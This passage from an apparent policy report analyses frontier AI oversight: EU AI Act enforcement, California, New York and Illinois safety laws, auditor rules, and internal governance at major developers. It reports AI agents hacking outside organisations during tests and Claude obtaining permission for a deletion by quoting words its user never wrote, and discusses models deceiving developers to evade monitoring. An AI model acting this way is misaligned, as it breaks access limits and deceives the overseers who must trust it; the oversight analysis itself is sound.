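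The Code also requires developers to have independent external evaluators test the model, which the Act does not, but it allows two exceptions. A developer can skip this testing for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the testing if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the omission in its Model Report.

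Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, since repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce experts. But the developer initially decides whether a new model is similar enough and whether a candidate is qualified enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that few qualified assessors exist, so the second exception may apply often. It also notes that developers have considerable power over the terms on which outsiders test their models. The AI Office could challenge a weak justification if it has the staff to read the report closely.

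### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

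The AI Office could use these powers to expose a manager who repeats a failed safety test under easier conditions and leaves out the first result. It could ask for every result, and the Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Because it is difficult to know what to ask, the AI Office has opened a confidential tool for people who work with a developer to report violations, and a separate channel for downstream providers to complain about the companies whose models they use.

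So far the Commission has publicly confirmed using only its mildest power, the request for information. In October 2026 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during tests that summer. Citing the Euronews report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

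On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The latest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), was published two days later and quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they affected any organisation based in the EU.

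### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The companies' best legal defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that another article of the Act puts such models outside its scope. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers argued in October that this put them out of the Commission's reach.

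Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that it covers incidents before a model's launch. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The duty to notify the Commission can also arise while a model is still in training. Given these provisions, it would be odd if a break-in were exempt because it happened before launch. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar theory, that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

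The exclusion covers research "before" a model goes on the market, so it fits poorly if the company was testing a model it already sold, and much better if the model never reached a customer. The hardest case is a model that breaks out during testing and goes on sale a few months later. The Commission could then say that, from the day of release, the developer owed a full account of the model's development, including the break-in. Outsiders would still have had no right to hear about the break-in when it happened, which is when they could have done most about it.

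The same uncertainty affects internal deployment. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, except for models with systemic risk. On this reading, a powerful unreleased model that does research inside the company might be covered.

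The Commission's later guidelines describe internal use more narrowly, mentioning internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer could argue that its research agents meet neither condition, and that a model running only in California isn't on the European market. EU law therefore gives outsiders one of their weakest claims to information when an unreleased model is speeding up AI research, even though this is among the cases where they need it most.

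### Criticisms and replies

Specialist lawyers don't expect the Act's text to settle such questions. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The Commission's guidelines help companies predict what it will do, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and until it does, a developer with good lawyers can contest an awkward request.

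The EU replies that the law is strong enough. It forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards "entirely inadequate" in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The fines are large enough to matter to a frontier developer, but whether they change what developers do in testing depends on how the Commission, and eventually the court, reads the research exclusion.

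Another criticism is that the Act doesn't require developers to publish their technical documentation. The Code only encourages them to consider it. Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency chapter, was also a lead writer of the California Report, which argued that public disclosure should often take priority. The chapter doesn't give it priority, presumably because the Act doesn't. The Safety and Security chapter goes a little further and asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

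The argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell a regulator more if competitors and attackers can't read what they disclose. Officials who receive the documentation must protect trade secrets, and the AI Office may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work. But these limits also mean that outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office asked any questions, or whether they were good ones. If it never requests a developer's documentation, the only outside readers may be downstream providers, who receive a shorter version.

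Much therefore depends on the AI Office's staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. On 9 October 2026, the European Commission convened a special meeting of that panel on incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The panel can advise on what to look for, but the office's staff must still read the Model Reports and decide which ones to doubt.

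## United States law: state duties and federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to disclose the risks of their models, so the main American duties come from the states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begins taking effect in stages on the same day. All three apply to the same few companies and rely mostly on documents those companies write about themselves, though only Illinois will also require them to hire an outsider to check.

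### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of experts what to do instead. SB 53 puts the main recommendations of their California Report into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 53 included independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them in response to opposition. They also raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

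The final text of California's SB 53, recorded in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two levels of duty. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

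Nearly all of them concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A hospital chatbot that misled hundreds of patients, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

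A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model would be considered dangerous, the safeguards the company would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so it could set very high thresholds and still satisfy the law by describing them.

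The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is SB 53's main protection against value drift. If a company dropped its promise that a person will approve every large training run, outsiders would learn of the change and could read the reason, though perhaps a month after the change took effect. The law doesn't let the state reject a bad reason. If managers left the promise in the framework but secretly made exceptions, they would be breaking the law, but probably only insiders would know. The duty to follow the framework also gives companies a reason to draft it vaguely, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a general promise than a specific one.

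Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a short report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The law doesn't give a deployer, such as a hospital that builds on the model, the right to ask for anything more.

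### Internal use and incidents

The release report doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, but SB 53 requires some disclosure about them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

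This is about as often as Charnock and colleagues proposed for their reports on internal deployment, but the contents are much less detailed. A summary of a risk assessment could state that the risk is low and leave out facts such as the share of training changes that an expert reviews. Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, but it provides for little verification, because it doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand the full assessment, test the model or inspect the company.

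The law bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and bars a large developer from making one about whether it follows its framework. A manager who leaves a failed safety test out of a system card might therefore expose the company to a penalty, even if every sentence in the card is true. The company could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

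Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
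- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft. The fourth kind of event is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but it must show a higher risk of catastrophe. When Claude got permission for a deletion by quoting words its user had never written, it deceived someone at Anthropic during real work, but a single deletion hardly shows such a risk. Even the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 may not have met the threshold.

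The public will learn about incidents mainly from an annual report by the Office of Emergency Services, first due on 1 January 2027. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information, and because so few companies are covered, the report may contain little detail.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. A developer below the threshold has some of the same duties but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for neglecting them.

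### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a more demanding law than California's and then weakened it. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to give state officials unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul wrote at the time that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it, according to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one modelled on California's SB 53 and dropped the audit requirement.

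The amended act still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), can also make rules, so it could specify how much detail is enough. Large developers must pay the office's costs, which may help it avoid the staff shortage that worries critics of the EU's AI Office. They must also register and name their owners, including everyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is privately held. This could help an investigator who suspects that someone is steering the company for private ends.

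Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws and finds their thresholds for coverage essentially identical. The laws also define a critical safety incident the same way, so under the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois, developers will report the same few events sooner.

| Recipient or rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
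|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Public: safety framework | Yes; material changes within 30 days | Yes; material changes within 30 days | Yes; material changes within 30 days |
| Public: report on a released model | By release | By release | By release; risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Regulator: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
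| Regulator: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
| Suitable authority: imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Downstream providers and deployers | Public documents only | Public documents only | Public documents only |
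| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

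The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the audit's scope as compliance with "this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and published reports. Because that section requires a company to follow its own framework, the auditor must check whether it did. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could reasonably compare a system card with the test results behind it. But the section sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company with a weak framework can pass the audit by following it. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

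The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The act doesn't require companies to change auditors after a set number of years, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

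The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything the company published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are understandable precautions against theft, but an auditor who can't copy a document will find it harder to notice next year that someone has changed it. The act doesn't say whether "materials" include the model itself, or whether the auditor may interview staff. The company could argue that checking compliance with a framework doesn't require the training records that might reveal a secret loyalty.

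The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. These details give readers some idea of how thorough the audit was, unless they are redacted. The lead auditor signs the report.

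The report goes to the company first. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The act does not clearly entitle those officials to see an unredacted report. It gives them access on request "with redactions", but another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in their possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to have some. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

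This arrangement is odd if the aim is to catch corruption, because the auditor reports to the company being audited, which decides what to remove before the state reads the report. An auditor who finds a serious danger has no duty under the act to tell anyone else, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it. The signed report still has some value, because an executive who wants to hide a failed test must deceive the auditor or persuade a named person to sign a false report. The audit should also catch some drift, such as quiet exceptions to a rule that is still in the framework, but it will do less about drift that the company has written into the framework.

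Finding good auditors will be difficult. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. They advise developers to start looking now.

### Rules for the auditors

Illinois requires audits but sets only a general test of competence for auditors. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither these laws nor existing California law requires a frontier developer to hire one.

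SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise the state has recognised. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what they must show, and when it can suspend them. It must consider, among other things, an auditor's technical skill, conflicts of interest, and whether it depends on the company it assesses. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from that company, but not one that depends on the findings. Grounds for suspension could include misrepresentations in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Each recognised auditor must also send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

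The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and their companies may be quick to object to a standard that favours a competitor. But the companies also share an interest in audits that are cheap and easy to pass.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early, more ambitious version of the bill, in which private bodies would certify models as safe. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the least demanding certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature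 Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the organisation Fathom as its sponsor.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. This requirement could keep out unqualified firms that sell easy approvals, but its effect will depend largely on how broadly the state interprets "audit". If the term included informal testing by academics, the law might discourage some of the outside research that the California Report wanted to protect.

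Virginia's HB 797 requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

An auditor recognised in California could eventually carry out the audit that Illinois requires. But California's criteria are due by the same day that the Illinois audit duty starts, so developers may choose their first auditors before any state has recognised one.

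### California's next proposals

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to strengthen SB 53. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), argues that the public knows about that summer's loss-of-control incidents largely because companies chose to disclose them. The bill would require companies to report such incidents. It would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, and from 24 hours to one hour when lives are at imminent risk.

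AB 1 would also have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, whereas in Illinois the company picks its own auditor. State assignment should make it harder for a developer to get a lenient evaluator. It would also shift some of the risk of corruption to the officials who make the assignments, who would need their own conflict-of-interest rules.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which could suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). SB 53 does not give the office this power.

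The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Changing the test from revenue to spending would extend the definition to well-funded laboratories that train powerful models but have few or no customers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, backs AB 1, which the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project co-sponsor. Newsweek quotes several supporters and no opponents, but developers had hardly had time to respond. SB 53 lost its audit duty and its lower revenue threshold because of opposition, and AB 1 contains stronger versions of both.

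The same three backers support SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Each month, developers would publish how they divide their computing between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing a company uses for frontier research and require a minimum share for safety. The monthly figures would help detect value drift, because they would show whether a company was gradually moving computing away from safety work. Companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work, so the verifier would need to check what each category contains.

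### Federal proposals and the override of state law

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that it would slow development. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a government review of new frontier models. Latham & Watkins describes the review as voluntary, so officials get access only if a developer agrees.

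The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further. Newsweek reports that it would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It could therefore conflict with some of the testing and control requirements in California's new bills.

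The usual argument for an override is that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. So far the burden is modest. Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only small adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. The argument will become stronger if states pass bills as different as AB 1 and SB 27. The main argument against an override is that it would take effect while AI is progressing very rapidly. If Congress passed the draft in 2027 and courts read it to cover Illinois's audit, the country's only mandatory audit of frontier developers might not begin before 2030. The federal framework would determine what replaced it.

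Some state officials also want federal rules, including Governor Newsom, who called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditor laws. All three state laws already let companies meet certain duties by complying with a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. This option covers incident reporting in California and New York, and the whole act in Illinois, where the federal standard must also require independent audits.

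Anthropic has circulated its own proposal in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state law, saying the current wording was not precise enough. The court test could be hard for a regulator to pass, because the developer would hold most of the evidence and the evaluator who could find the rest might not have had to meet any public standard.

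### What older law can already compel

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from AI developers without a new AI law because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission sought records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

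The commission can subpoena much of the information that state laws don't require developers to disclose, including internal messages as well as finished reports. It can ask about an incident even if nobody was injured. If a developer told customers that its safeguards were working when they were switched off, the commission could treat that as deception, regardless of the risk of catastrophe. The hospital could benefit from such a case because the law protects buyers from misleading claims.

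But the commission has to suspect something before it knows what to request, and by then the harm may already have happened. Its inquiries are also largely confidential, and its leaders decide which companies to pursue. Such investigations are therefore better suited to exposing a past deception than to detecting a gradual decline in a company's standards.

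## Company records: what leaders are told

Regulators and auditors mostly see what a company has recorded about itself, and the company's directors often see less. A worrying test result may pass through several people before it reaches anyone who can stop a launch, and some of those people have reasons to play it down.

Most listed companies, and financial firms in particular, divide this work according to the three-lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the staff who provide the product and manage its risks. The second is the risk function, made up of specialists in areas such as compliance and security who advise those staff, monitor them and challenge their judgements. The third is internal audit, which assesses whether the company's risk management works. It is independent of management and reports directly to the board, but its members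 often work for the company, so it is not an outside check.

### What each line can hide

The people who build a model at an AI company often test it too. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, lists several ways their tests can mislead. Developers may never test for a particular danger, or may test for it in laboratory conditions that reveal little about real use. They may also play down a bad result, perhaps without realising it, because they want to release the model quickly.

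In the earlier example, a model fails a safety test three weeks before launch and does better on an easier one. The safety team can report the second result alone. The risk function will notice the omission only if it can see a log of every test, including those nobody wrote up.

The risk function can hide from executives that it dropped an objection. For example, a risk officer might object to the easier test, give way after a difficult meeting, and then tell the executives only that the function has reviewed the results.

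Executives, in turn, control most of the information directors get. Non-executive directors work part-time, and Schuett warns that executives may tell them what they want to hear. For example, the board might get one slide that rates the risk as moderate.

Internal audit gives directors a source of information that doesn't pass through the executives, but it can't examine everything. The head of internal audit proposes a plan, and the board approves it. If the plan leaves out the internal use of unreleased models, the auditors won't check it, and directors may take the absence of findings as a sign that nothing is wrong.

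### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Schuett mainly argues that a board needs reports from two people. The chief risk officer tells it how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that estimate, for instance by warning that the company's method of evaluating risk is flawed.

Internal auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety framework. The pauses that some frameworks promise would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could attend these staff members' meetings, interview them and read their documents, which few outsiders can do. Schuett adds that staff could bring concerns to internal audit in confidence, without sending dangerous information outside the company.

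Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But companies that take risk seriously are probably more likely to set up a good internal audit team, so the team may not be the only cause of these results.

Internal audit also slows down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He replies that haste is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weak because investors could see Bard's mistakes, and they can't punish a company for a danger it keeps to itself.

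Managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, which is the more serious limitation for catching corruption. A board can make this harder by choosing the team's leader and setting that person's pay itself. Board control doesn't help if the directors are part of the problem, and Schuett regards outside auditors as an important complement. Qualified internal auditors are also scarce, as are qualified people for the outside audits that Illinois will require.

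*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three subjects that an internal audit team could examine: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's decision-making. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and the findings soon go out of date. Major releases come roughly every 110 days, so a team that examined one model a year would miss about two out of three releases.

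Gomez and colleagues expect findings about decision-making to stay valid longest, because companies rarely change who has authority over what. This may be too optimistic for AI companies. Anthropic revises its safety policy so often that an auditor who checked the rules in force in January 2026 would have had to start again several times by July.

Gomez and colleagues also describe a trade-off over access. Auditors who can see code, logs and test results reach sounder conclusions, but each additional auditor is another person who could leak secrets. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes the team less independent. They favour a mixed team led by an employee, with outside specialists doing some of the work and each person seeing only the material their task requires.

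### What the law requires of leaders

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to decide who will assess whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, to document that choice, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Code lets companies choose how to organise the assessment, so a company can comply without an internal audit function. The duty should still help investigators, because after a failure the AI Office could ask who was responsible for the assessment and what they told the board. A director who had received a clear warning would find it hard to claim they didn't know.

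California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let some employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

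The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections partly resolve Bommasani and colleagues' complaint about whistleblower laws, since an employee can report a grave danger even if the company has broken no rule. But they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who sees a manager order an easier test, would probably not qualify.

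Anonymity may do little to protect an employee who reports a failed test. If only four people saw the test, executives can guess who reported it. The report could also reach the directors too late. If the employee reports the failure three weeks before a launch and the directors are updated quarterly, they could hear about it two months after the launch.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

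OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risks enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and the full board receives periodic briefings, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

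OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. Under it, a second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. These directors presumably depend on their American colleagues for most of what they know. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that judgement. An auditor could later check whether any of those conditions had arisen. However, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to show this record to either board before a launch.

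Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. Before it did, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer and take complaints about the officer to the board. The trust can elect and remove some directors, which gives it a remedy if the board ignores it. It can now also request outside reviews of risk reports, so it need not rely entirely on what executives tell it.

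OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". At Anthropic, Schuett notes, the board has to approve updates to the policy. Approval protects better against value drift because directors have to take responsibility for each change, but Anthropic has still changed its policy frequently.

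Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils reviewed and approved the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The framework listed three councils as examples but did not specify which had final authority. Schuett described one of them, the Responsibility and Safety Council, as mostly concerned with the company's ethics principles.

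The table draws on documents of different ages, from 2024 to 2026, so some details may have changed.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the risk assessment? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Internal councils |
| Who decides on release? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Not clearly stated |
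| Who can overrule them? | The board; the trust can replace some directors | The board; its safety committee can delay a release | Alphabet, as the owner |
| What do directors or trustees see? | The decision and the evidence; regular briefings for the trust | Periodic briefings; material changes to the framework | Not stated |
| How can staff object? | Anonymous report to the officer; SB 53 channel | Reporting an incident; SB 53 channel | SB 53 channel |

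Schuett found no public evidence that any frontier developer has an internal audit function, though he allowed that some might have one under another name. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention one. Anthropic has a team that tries to show how its alignment methods could fail. This work is useful and similar to internal audit, but internal audit would also examine the managers who receive the team's findings. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, where internal audit is standard, so its internal auditors may examine some of its AI work.

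Directors can find it hard to use their power to overrule a chief executive. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Staff and the public objected, Altman returned, and several directors left. Schuett cautions that many details never became public and that internal audit might not have changed the outcome. Still, if an independent team had documented a finding, the directors could have shown it to the staff.

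### What a paper trail can prove

Suppose an auditor investigating a disputed launch obtains the dated test log, the risk function's written advice, the release decision and the board papers. If the log contains two tests and only one appears in the board papers, someone left the other out before the papers reached the board, and the dates will narrow down who. The auditor can establish this without deciding how dangerous the model is.

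An auditor could also compare the reasons leaders gave for accepting risk at launches in successive years, and check whether leaders had begun to accept results they once treated as grounds for delay. This is easier if the company keeps earlier drafts and the objections to them.

Records reveal much less about decisions people made in conversation, and nothing about tests nobody thought to run. They can show that a warning reached a director's inbox but not that the director understood it.

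In August 2026, OpenAI made an internal finding public unusually soon after reaching it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. "Critical" is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and it calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

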